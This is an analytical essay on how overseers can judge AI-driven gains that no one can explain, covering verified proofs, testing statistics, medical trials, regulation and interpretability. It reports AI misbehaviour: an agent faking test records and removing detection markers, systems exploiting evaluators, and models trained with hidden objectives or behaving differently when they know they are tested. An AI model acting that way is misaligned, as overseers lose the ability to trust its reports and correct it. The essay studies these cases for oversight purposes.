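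People have a similar dispute about Anthropic, whose models began to improve about twice as fast in late 2025. Many credit coding agents. In a recent comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist points out that improvement in OpenAI's models sped up by about as much in 2024, when agents were still too weak to explain it. People usually attribute that earlier change to large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, which Anthropic may simply have started later.

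Pachocki's forecast also suggests caution about how much AI has contributed so far. He thinks a burst of new training algorithms, found partly by AI, could come as early as 2027 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). If AI-found algorithms had already caused most of the acceleration in 2026, one might expect him to say the burst was under way.

Loss also leaves out a large part of progress. Lorica gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a broad index of capabilities. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's loss curve in response to OpenAI's, explains that loss does not depend on this later stage of training. Any gains that agents have found at that stage would be missing from both companies'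 curves.

The companies have published how fast their models improved and, in OpenAI's case, how often agents finish their tasks. These figures don't show which changes produced which gains, or who or what found the changes. AI-run search probably contributes something to frontier progress, since AlphaEvolve was already saving Google training time in 2025, but nobody outside the companies can tell how much it contributes.

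A developer could know exactly why each change lowered the loss and still not know how the resulting model computes its answers. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki writes that the various methods in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from "a much simpler and less interpretable process", training a network to predict a very large amount of data.

### Making the search explain its results

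Some researchers want automated design to produce explanations along with gains. *From Performance to Understanding* (Van Stein, Kononova and Bäck, 2025) proposes a four-stage cycle. First, a language model searches for better algorithms. Researchers then run many versions of the algorithms on many problems to estimate how much each component and setting contributed. Next, they describe what the problems have in common, such as whether each has one best region or many separate ones. Finally, they turn the results into rules about which components suit which kinds of problem, and give these rules to the language model for the next search.

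The second stage is a larger version of an ablation. An existing tool, IOHxplainer, fits a statistical model to a large collection of results and uses it to estimate which parts matter. This could reveal that one part helps only when another is present, which removing one part at a time can miss.

The proposal is a plan, not an experiment. It distinguishes explaining results already collected from predicting how an algorithm will perform on new problems, and it acknowledges that full prediction is beyond current methods and computing power. An overseer worried about hidden failures mostly needs prediction.

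In *ResearchEVO*, Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) separate the search from the explanation. Their system first looks for the best algorithm by score alone. A second program then searches the literature, runs more experiments and writes a paper about why the winning algorithm works. They argue that a scientist who has to explain everything while still experimenting will try only things that are easy to explain. The wheel experiment gives this some support, since students who inherited half of the right theory tried a narrower range of wheels.

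The system found new methods for correcting errors in quantum computers and for training networks to solve physics equations. Zhao and colleagues say that people can interpret both methods and that every source cited in the automatically written papers exists. This improves on systems that invent references, but a paper that cites real sources can still give a false explanation.

The bigger difficulty is that the second program starts from a winner it cannot change and looks for the best paper about it, so it may write a convincing explanation whether or not it has found the true cause. Ioffe and Szegedy's explanation of batch normalization was also convincing until Santurkar and colleagues tested it. For the same reason, the experiments in ResearchEVO's second stage are better evidence than its prose. If someone removes the part that supposedly causes a gain and the gain stays, the explanation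 is wrong.

Tests like this are quick on a small model. Removing each of Karpathy's 20 changes in turn would take 20 five-minute runs, or less than two hours. Removing every possible pair would take another 190 runs, or about 16 hours. Outside estimates that gw cites put the largest frontier training runs at three to four months, so a developer can't repeat the full run even once for each change. It has to test the explanation on smaller models and hope that the answer stays the same at larger scale, which it didn't for the new optimizers.

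## When can tests or proofs replace an explanation?

In October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each published an algorithm that most computer scientists had believed impossible. AI models had found both. At first nobody fully understood how they worked, but a computer had checked the proofs, so people could be sure the algorithms were correct.

The algorithms solve 3-SAT, a problem with *n* variables that can each be true or false, and a list of conditions that each mention three of them, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The question is whether any setting of the variables meets every condition. Trying all the settings takes up to 2ⁿ steps. The new algorithms need fewer steps than should be possible under the exponential time hypothesis, which researchers had used since 1999 to argue that many other problems are hard. The hypothesis is that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least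 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, for some fixed number *c* above zero.

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16, with no human input, while writing 14 million tokens. The paper's web page labels human understanding of the algorithm "some parts".

### Proofs that a computer has checked

Both companies also wrote their proofs in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. A Lean proof must include a statement of the theorem and every step, even the obvious ones. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Anyone who trusts the kernel can then rely on the theorem, regardless of who or what wrote the proof or how many attempts failed first. In an ordinary search, luck usually accounts for part of the winner's score,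 but the kernel rejects a proof with a false step every time.

OpenAI's result on matrix multiplication is a more extreme case, because the proof is 111 pages long and contradicts what many experts expected. The obvious way to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices (grids of numbers) takes about *n*³ multiplications. Volker Strassen reduced this to about *n*^2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 others had reached *n*^2.371. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that many researchers thought the true exponent was 2. On November 24 OpenAI published a proof that it is exactly 9/4.

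An outsider can check the formal version without following the 111 pages. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes rebuilding the whole Lean proof from its source files and running it through two separately written checkers. Both accepted all 95,910 definitions and theorems. The second checker guards against a bug in the first, which a proof-writing program might learn to exploit, as other AI systems have exploited their evaluators.

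In both cases, people began to understand the results soon afterwards. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs of the 3-SAT result within days. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an "elementary and self-contained" 18-page proof, which Cook describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026). Mazor and Pass had used ChatGPT extensively, but wrote that the main ideas were their own.

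OpenAI had released the faster method for multiplying matrices in October, before it could prove that no method is faster. Pass soon found an independent proof of that method too, and Amir Shpilka's *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4* (2026) gave an explicit algorithm. Another group extended the method to every number system in which you can add, subtract, multiply and divide. They also showed that arguments of this kind can't get below 9/4, which helps explain why the method works as well as it does. So the intellectual debt on these results was small compared with aspirin's.

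People could check a proof without understanding it long before AI wrote any. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recalls spending many hours in 1985 on a handwritten proof by Johan Håstad, until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present it, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition. Fortnow had none, and didn't really understand the result until years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof.

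### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only the statement that somebody wrote down. The theorem about 3-SAT describes how the number of steps grows, and that growth rate doesn't help with any realistic problem. For *n* variables, OpenAI's algorithm takes roughly 2 to the power of *n* × (log log *n*)/√(log *n*) steps. If we ignore the constants that such formulas leave out and use base-2 logarithms, the fraction equals 1 at 65,536 variables. Below that size, except in trivially small cases, the formula gives no saving over trying every setting. The fraction falls to one half only at 2^256 (about 10^77) variables. Fortnow writes in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the algorithm will never beat the solvers that engineers already use.

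A formal proof can also establish less than its paper claims. OpenAI's Lean proof for 3-SAT gives a slightly weaker limit than the paper. For matrix multiplication, the paper covers algorithms that use division and the formal proof does not, though Maier notes that this difference is small because of Strassen's work from 1973. The formal statement also requires exact answers, whereas the processors that train neural networks round their numbers.

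Someone therefore has to read the formal statement and decide whether it matches the question people cared about. In October, OpenAI released solutions or partial solutions to 372 mathematics problems. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that 42 percent came with a complete Lean proof, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Checking the statements takes work, but far less than reading the proofs. According to Maier, the file that states the 9/4 theorem is short and readable. The three papers that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error had no Lean proofs.

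Writing a formal proof can also expose cases that people skip. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) gives the example of a classic argument that requires *n*ᵏ/2ⁿ to be less than 1, where *n* is the length of the input. On paper, authors tend to ignore that this fails for short inputs. If *k* is 2, it fails at lengths 2, 3 and 4, and Lean won't accept the proof until someone handles those lengths separately. The drawback is that Lean also requires proofs of things no mathematician would bother to mention. The hard part of the same argument to formalize was a step so obvious that Fortnow had left it out of an earlier account.

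Lean might have caught the bug in Bentley's binary search, but only if someone had described the computer's arithmetic correctly. CompCert, a compiler that translates C programs into processor instructions, shows the benefits and limits of proofs for real software. Its makers proved that most stages of the translation preserve the program's behavior. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues reported that they tested compilers on random programs and found more than 325 new bugs, including some in every compiler they tried. The bugs they found in CompCert were all outside the part the proof covered. They found no wrong translations in the proved part after six years of processor time.

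People can also miss what a correct proof is useful for. While proving the 9/4 theorem, OpenAI's model proved a new lower limit on the work needed to decide whether all the items in a list are different, a problem on which researchers had been stuck since the 1970s. The company had not pointed this out. According to *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026), Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed it while reading the paper. The Lean check was enough to assure OpenAI that the theorem was correct, but it did not show that one step in the proof might be nearly as important as the theorem.

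For many systems, nobody can write down the requirement. No one has a formal definition of a cat in a photograph, or of a reply that flatters the user too much, so developers can only collect examples and test.

### Counting trials without a failure

Suppose a system fails each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who has seen no failures can ask how large *p* could be before such a clean record would be a surprise, meaning something that happens less than 5 percent of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives

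*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If there are no failures in *n* trials, the tester can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate is probably below one in 1,000. Showing that it is below one in a million takes three million trials without a failure, and a system must be much more reliable than that to be likely to pass. A system with a failure rate of exactly one in a million has only a 5 percent chance of passing. To have a 95 percent chance, it would have to fail about once in 58 million trials. If the testers allow a single failure, the upper limit on the failure rate after *n* trials rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so they need more trials to make the same claim.

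These numbers are manageable for many purposes. An email-sorting program could be tested on three million old messages in an afternoon. A bank might be satisfied to know that a fraud detector misses fewer than one case in 1,000, and tests could show this without anyone explaining how the detector works. The rule is much less helpful when failures have to be extremely rare.

### A billion hours

In civil aviation, engineers commonly require that a failure which would bring down the plane happen less than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing that software meets this standard would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 34 years. If a copy failed, the engineers would have to fix the bug and start again, because the fixed software would be a new program.

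Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also considered the obvious way around it, which is to have several teams write the same program separately and use the majority result. It is easy enough to test each program to one failure in 10,000 hours. If two such programs have unrelated failures, both will fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours.

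It isn't safe to assume that separately written versions of a program will have unrelated failures. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of one program on a million inputs, and versions failed together far more often than expected by chance. Engineers could try to measure how often two versions fail together, but showing that this happens less than once in a billion hours takes as long as testing a single program to that standard. GenProg's patches had a similar problem, since different patches for one bug tended to be wrong on the same inputs.

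Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, also writing in 1993, put the limits of a clean record in another way. Suppose that before testing, someone treats every failure rate *λ* as equally likely, and that the program then runs for *t* hours without failing. The updated probability density for *λ* is *t*e^(−*λt*), and the chance of surviving another *t* hours is

∫₀^∞ *t*e^(−*λt*) e^(−*λt*) d*λ* = 1/2.

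A year without failure supports only a 50% chance that the next year will also be free of failures. Anyone more confident than that is relying on something besides the test, such as knowledge of how the program works or experience with similar programs. That knowledge may well be sound, but an overseer should ask where it came from.

### When use differs from the test

These figures all assume that the system will meet the same mix of conditions in use as in testing. Suppose 1 percent of real use is under conditions the test never included. The system might fail every time under those conditions, so after 3,000 clean trials the overall failure rate could be as high as 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01, or about 1.1 percent. After three million, it could still be 1 percent, because more trials of the same kind shrink only the first term.

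Random tests can miss a fault that affects real inputs. The one-layer sorting networks trained by Gatmiry and colleagues failed on shuffled lists of consecutive numbers. If a tester draws 16 different numbers at random from 1 to 128, they are consecutive about once in 8 × 10^17 draws, so random testing would almost certainly have missed the fault. The fault is harmless if real lists look like the random ones, but many real lists are shuffled runs of consecutive numbers, such as the page numbers of a document that is out of order.

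Tests are even less reliable when an attacker can choose the conditions a system faces. Testers could have shown the image networks found by search any number of ordinary pictures without learning how easily an attacker could fool them.

### Drugs that nobody can explain

Medicine accepts treatments on the strength of trials even when nobody knows how they work. The manufacturer of modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, states in the leaflet that its mechanism is unknown. Doctors gave aspirin for some 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, which contribute to pain and fever. Researchers did not explain the chemistry more fully until the 1990s. *Identifying Mechanism-of-Action Targets for Drugs and Probes* (Gregori-Puigjané et al., 2012) cites estimates that 7 percent of approved drugs have no known main target in the body and that up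 to 18 percent lack a well-defined mechanism.

The rule of three applies to patients as well. A trial of 3,000 people has a 74 percent chance of missing a side effect that affects one person in 10,000. If five million people later take the drug, about 500 of them will have the side effect. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports of harm after they approve a drug.

There don't seem to be any published figures on whether companies and regulators withdraw drugs of unknown mechanism more often than other drugs, though such figures would be very useful. A simple count might mislead, since many unexplained drugs are old, and the dangerous old ones disappeared long ago.

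A drug can fail even when its mechanism is well understood. Knowing how aspirin works helped chemists design rofecoxib (Vioxx) to relieve pain without aspirin's damage to the stomach. The manufacturer withdrew it in 2004 after a trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. But pharmacologists who knew the mechanism had suggested in 1999 that such drugs might promote blood clots, because they reduce a substance that helps prevent clotting. The theory gave people a reason to look for this harm, but it took trials to show how large it was.

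### The arrhythmia trial

The best-known case of a good explanation leading to deaths involves heart drugs. Many people who survive a heart attack have frequent extra heartbeats, and in the 1970s and 1980s doctors knew that these patients were more likely to die suddenly. Such deaths usually begin with a dangerous disturbance of the heart's rhythm, which an extra beat can set off. Several drugs suppressed extra beats very effectively, so many doctors prescribed them, expecting them to save lives.

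The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began enrolling patients in 1987, tested the theory with three drugs: encainide, flecainide and moricizine. In the opening phase, doctors tried the drugs on each patient until they found one that removed at least 80 percent of the extra beats. Only patients for whom they found such a drug went on to the main phase, where they were randomly assigned to receive either that drug or a placebo. This selection made the test very favorable to the theory.

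The organizers stopped giving encainide and flecainide in April 1989. In the final count, published in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs had died (8.3 percent), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 percent). That is about one extra death for every 21 people treated, after an average of ten months. Most of the extra deaths came from disturbances of the heart's rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. The study of moricizine continued, but in its first two weeks, 17 of 665 patients who took the drug died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who did not take it, and the organizers stopped that part too.

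The usual explanation now is that the drugs slow electrical signals in the heart. In muscle damaged by a heart attack, a slowed signal can circle back, set off the same area again and start a fatal disturbance of the heartbeat. So the drugs removed the extra beats but made the heart more vulnerable to this disturbance.

Doctors could not have seen this from their own patients. A doctor with 50 patients would have expected about four deaths on the drugs and two without, a difference that could easily be chance. The drugs could even have looked helpful. A later analysis of the trial found that patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress tended to live longer anyway, so the patients for whom a drug seemed to work best also did best.

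The theory was partly right, since extra beats do go with a higher risk of death, but like Moisseiff's theory of bridges, it was incomplete. The number of extra beats was a proxy for survival, and the drugs reduced that number while making survival worse. The trial counted deaths, so it didn't depend on the theory or the proxy, and it showed that the drugs were harmful before anyone could explain why.

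### Accuracy against explanation

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, while treatments such as aspirin and lithium helped people for decades when nobody could explain how they worked. He concludes that overseers should require evidence that a medical AI system is accurate for a particular task, and should not give up accuracy to get a system that can explain itself.

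The arrhythmia trial strongly supports London's distrust of explanations, and the case of Ignaz Semmelweis supports the claim that demanding explanations can do harm. In 1847 Semmelweis had the doctors in a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and the share of mothers who died fell from about 11 percent in 1846 to about 1 percent in 1848. Many doctors rejected the practice, partly because it didn't fit any accepted theory of disease.

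But London's position depends on testing the right outcome under the right conditions, and people need some knowledge to choose these. The eye-disease network in D'Amour and colleagues' study was accurate on four types of camera and less dependable on a fifth. London would reply that nobody should use the network with a camera it hasn't been validated for, which is reasonable when someone notices that the camera has changed. That rule is harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, because users bring it new tasks every day and no list of validated uses could keep up.

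Federica Russo and Jon Williamson defend a stricter standard in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007). They argue that establishing that a treatment causes an effect normally requires both evidence that the treatment makes a difference and evidence of a mechanism by which it could do so. The arrhythmia drugs don't count against this standard, because they would have failed it. Doctors had evidence of a mechanism but none that the drugs reduced deaths.

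Aspirin and handwashing are harder cases for them. They can answer that people need only evidence that some mechanism exists, not a full account of it, and that there was never much doubt that aspirin was doing something once it was in the blood. But every neural network meets a standard that weak, because nobody doubts that the network's weights produce its outputs. To be useful to an overseer, the standard would have to require enough detail to predict when an effect will disappear. Nobody has that much detail yet for most large AI models.

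Flint's claim that testing suffices only for simple artifacts has exceptions in both directions. Testers can check the tangled 28-input sorting networks completely, but they missed the bug in a short binary search. How well the tests cover the conditions of use seems to matter more than simplicity, although simple things are usually easier to cover. Flint's caution seems right where one wrong output would cause deaths, as in Flint's example, because that is where the rule of three requires the most tests. The same caution would be excessive for the email sorter.

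In *Our Days Are Numbered* (Computational Complexity, 2025), Fortnow raises a good objection to all demands for theory by asking whether people board planes because they understand the physics or because flying has a strong safety record. Passengers plainly rely on the record. But a new type of plane has no record before its first airline flight, and Butler and Finelli's calculations show that test flights cannot provide one. The engineers who approve the plane have to rely on knowing how its parts behave, and their understanding lets passengers ignore the physics.

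A newer objection is that insisting on human understanding might hold AI back. In *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) raise the possibility that some future discoveries will rest on mathematics that AI systems can pass to one another but cannot explain to people, in which case trying to understand them "might just slow down progress". They present this as a caveat without endorsing it, and think that models that predict without explaining are harder to supervise and correct. They argue that a contradiction can show people what to change in a wrong theory, while a black box that predicts badly can only be retrained.

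The results on 3-SAT and matrix multiplication give the objection some support. If OpenAI and Anthropic had waited to publish the proofs until people understood them, the results would have come out later and the Lean checks would have been no more reliable. But understanding came afterwards, so it delayed nothing, and it is likely to be worth the effort. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 of OpenAI's October results could use them for many other things, some of them practical. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, warns that scientists would find it hard to extend theories they don't understand, or to know when those theories fail.

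Weather forecasting is probably the best case for doing without an explanation. Shalyt and colleagues mention GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind that predicts the weather without explicit equations for how air moves. Forecasters can compare its predictions with the actual weather every day, so they would soon notice if it got worse, and most errors do little harm. Operators of a system meant to prevent a rare disaster have no such daily check.

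When a search can't be checked by proof, going ahead without an explanation doesn't always save time either. After its first success, NACA's work on engine cowlings stalled until the engineers began asking why the cowlings worked.

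## What can overseers require when developers cannot explain a gain?

Many regulators already oversee systems whose makers can't fully explain them. They mostly ask for documents and test results, and few ask why a change works.

### What the rules ask for now

American bank supervisors once came close to requiring banks to explain why a model performed better. In their 2011 guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, they told banks to check that each model was conceptually sound, and expected published research and accepted practice to support the theory behind it. A bank would have had trouble defending a credit model that beat the old one for unknown reasons. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies rescinded this guidance on April 17, 2026, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

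The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), has a looser test of conceptual soundness. The agencies write that evaluating the theory may be important for some models, while interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical for others. A bank could therefore defend an unexplained gain by showing that the new model predicts defaults better than several alternatives. The agencies still recommend comparing predictions with later outcomes and having independent experts challenge each model. They will not criticize a bank just for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents.

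In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a separate framework for those systems, which it calls "Super Intelligence", following an executive order (OCC, 2026). The framework suggests that banks base their controls on what could go wrong, and much less on how sophisticated the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists explainability as one of nine factors banks may consider, both before deployment and after a material change. The framework has no enforceable requirements, so an unexplained improvement could pass here too.

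American law is stricter about individual decisions. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses someone credit must give the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. But a bank can truthfully tell an applicant that their debts were too high and still not know why its new model is more accurate than the old one.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose models to document their key design choices, with the rationale and assumptions behind them, and to give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. The Act has similar requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, although the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them. However, a company could truthfully give the rationale "We tried 400 settings and this one scored best," and the Act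 doesn't clearly require a deeper one.

The Code of Practice that accompanies the Act goes further for the most powerful models. Companies that sign this voluntary code must explain to the AI Office why they consider a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would no longer hold. They must also leave a safety margin for the limits of their own assessments. An unexplained change could still meet these requirements, but a company that doesn't know why a change works will find it harder to list the conditions and ought to leave a wider margin.

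### A plan for changes that have not happened yet

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed procedure, designed for devices that keep changing. A manufacturer can get approval for a plan of future changes along with the device itself, then make those changes without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The agency published its guidance on these plans in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

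The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that the manufacturer list a limited number of specific changes, with a reason for each. Under the recommendations, the manufacturer sets the pass mark for each change in advance and keeps the test data away from the people developing the device. If a change fails, the manufacturer records the failure and does not implement it. The manufacturer also considers the effect of each change alone, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect.

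The manufacturer compares every new version with both the previous version and the original, because small losses can add up. If it compared each version only with the one before and tolerated a loss of half a percentage point, ten updates could produce a total loss of five points even though each one passed.

An unexplained improvement can pass if the plan allows that kind of change. A manufacturer could reasonably justify a plan to retrain its network on more patients' scans by saying that more data usually helps, and nobody would have to know what the network learned from them. But a search that might return any layout would not fit such a plan, because the FDA recommends giving a reason for each specific change to a network's layout or hyperparameters. The manufacturer would probably have to submit a new application for the layout the search found.

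The plan also lets the manufacturer retest a change that failed for a reason unrelated to the plan. This is sensible if, say, a scanner was faulty, but people are more likely to look for such a reason after a failure than after a success.

### Asking for the losers

Overseers can require a complete record of the search, which takes less understanding of the system than any other measure. The record covers how many candidates the developer tried, how it scored them and which ones it rejected. An overseer who knows the number of tries can estimate how much of the winner's score is due to luck. The rejected candidates are also useful because one of them may have scored almost as well and behaved better on something the score didn't measure.

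Medical trials give some evidence that such records change what people report. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at 55 large trials of treatments for heart disease, all funded by the same US institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit. Around that time, researchers began to register in advance which outcome they would judge a treatment by, and only two of the 25 later trials found a benefit. Other things changed over those decades, so registration may not explain the whole drop, but it makes it much harder to try many outcomes and report the best.

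A record won't show a fault that the score never measured. It is also only as reliable as whoever keeps it. The self-rewriting coding agent described in *Darwin Gödel Machine* faked test records and removed the markers meant to catch this, so a program that the agent can't alter should keep the record.

### Tests that somebody else keeps

A held-out test kept by an outsider catches gains that come from luck or overfitting, even when nobody knows how the system works. The usual difficulty is that the developer returns with new versions, and each result reveals a little about the test. The FDA asks manufacturers that plan to reuse test data how they will address this.

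Suppose the keeper of a test with *n* questions reveals only whether each candidate passed. Each answer can at most double the number of paths the developer might follow, so after *k* answers there are fewer than 2*ᵏ* candidates that the developer could have submitted. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, applied to all of them at once, gives at least a 95 percent chance that every measured accuracy is within

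√( ln(40 × 2*ᵏ*) / (2*n*) )

of the true one. For 10,000 questions, this is about 1.5 percentage points after one answer, 3 after 20 and 6 after 100. These are worst cases, and the history of ImageNet suggests that ordinary reuse does much less damage. But the formula gives the keeper a rough idea of when to write new questions. Exact scores reveal more than a pass or fail, which is why Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed in 2015 that contest organizers report a new score only when it clearly beats the contestant's previous best.

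Secret questions of the same kind as the developer's own will still miss the same faults.

### Changing what stayed the same

To find those faults, an overseer has to ask for tests under other conditions. The record of the search gives a good start in choosing them. An overseer can list whatever stayed constant while the search ran and ask the developer to vary it. For example, Thompson's circuit came to depend on the temperature of one laboratory, and Karpathy's training changes were all tested in five-minute runs on one machine. Choosing conditions this way requires some knowledge of the setting, but not an explanation of why the selected system works.

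Ablations show which parts of a change the developer can drop, which leaves the overseer with fewer parts to check. But they can miss a fault that appears only when two parts are combined, or only in a much larger model.

### The GPT-4o rollback

Some faults will get past these measures, so developers also release changes gradually, watch what happens and keep the old version ready to restore. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows the benefits and limits of this approach.

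The update changed how OpenAI rewarded the model. At this stage of training, several reward signals rate the model's replies, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse.

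The update had done well in OpenAI's offline evaluations and in an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a few users given the new version with those of users who still have the old one. The doubts came from some of the experts who talk to each new model before launch, in what the company calls a "vibe check". Sycophancy wasn't on their list of things to check, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style.

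OpenAI therefore had to choose between good numbers and a vague unease. It went with the numbers and later called this "the wrong call". A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because people often enjoy flattery and the test would have shown with even more certainty that users liked the new model.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model praised virtually any idea and even supported delusions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night to limit the harm. It began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

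OpenAI's emergency response was quick, and it worked because the company still had the old model. But it had gone from a small test to all its users in about a day. If it had stopped at 1 percent of users, about 5 million people a week would still have used the new model, enough to produce plenty of complaints.

OpenAI then said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when it couldn't measure them well and the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy, give its experts' impressions more weight, let some volunteers try new versions early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. The sycophancy tests guard against a repeat of this fault, but the power to block a launch on an expert's doubts seems more valuable because it could stop a fault that nobody has identified yet.

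Monitoring works best when harm is quick, visible and reversible. OpenAI's users posted examples of the flattery within days, but a fault that made medical advice slightly worse for a few thousand people might never have been noticed. A company can withdraw a model and restore the old version, but that won't remove any training data or code the withdrawn model has already written for its successor.

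### Looking inside the model

A reviewer can also give the same prompts to the model from before and after a change, and read the replies that differ most. The reviewer doesn't have to guess beforehand what might have gone wrong. Language models often give different replies to the same prompt, so the reviewer should first compare the old version with itself to see how much variation is normal. This method misses faults that both versions share and faults that none of the prompts bring out.

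Interpretability researchers try to go further by examining a model's internal activity to find out what it has learned. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people could do this. They deliberately gave a language model the objective of pleasing the reward model, the program that rates replies during training, even when this made its answers worse.

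To do this, they invented 52 biases and trained the model on made-up documents claiming that reward models have them. One supposed bias was that reward models rate recipes higher when they include chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. They then trained the model to exploit most of the biases and to avoid revealing its objective. The model also exploited some biases that they had left out of this later training, which suggests that it had learned something more general than the specific biases it was trained to exploit.

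Four teams who knew only that something was wrong with the model had three days to find out what. The three that succeeded had access to the model's weights and training data. Their methods included searching the data, prompting the model in ways that exposed the problem, and using sparse autoencoders, which break down a network's activity into many separate features that people can try to label. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, failed.

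This is good evidence that access matters, though one unsuccessful team is a small sample. The test was also easier than a real audit, because the teams knew there was something to find and the training data contained documents describing the biases. If a model picks up a flaw by accident, its training data may contain no such description.

Later work supports this second concern. Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with hidden behaviors for *AuditBench* (2026) and had an AI agent audit them with different sets of tools. Models that learned their behavior from made-up documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from example conversations. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that sent the model many varied prompts.

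Anthropic has also used interpretability in real pre-release checks. While testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers compared the model's internal features at different points in training and found that those related to fake or suspicious situations had grown stronger. When they suppressed internal signs that the model knew it was being tested, it misbehaved more often in some cases. A reviewer who read only the model's replies would have thought it somewhat safer than it was.

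### How far can interpretability go?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is among the optimists. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he set a goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027. Leo Gao of OpenAI also defends the aim of fully understanding how networks compute. Gao and colleagues trained small transformers in which most of the weights were zero, and found that the parts responsible for simple tasks were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary networks. People could follow some of these parts step by step. But such networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary ones of equal ability.

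Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, does not expect interpretability to reliably reveal a deceptive model, though he still thinks it is useful as one check among several. In 2025 his team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests. Later that year, the team announced that it was moving away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and toward problems on which it could measure progress.

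An overseer doesn't have to settle this dispute, because both sides agree that no current method can certify that a large model has no hidden objective. An overseer can therefore rely much more on an audit that finds a fault than on one that finds nothing.

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes using interpretability earlier, during training. The company describes current practice as "guess-and-check", in which developers train a model, evaluate it, adjust something and try again. Goodfire wants to examine what each training example would teach the model and let developers keep only the parts of that lesson they want.

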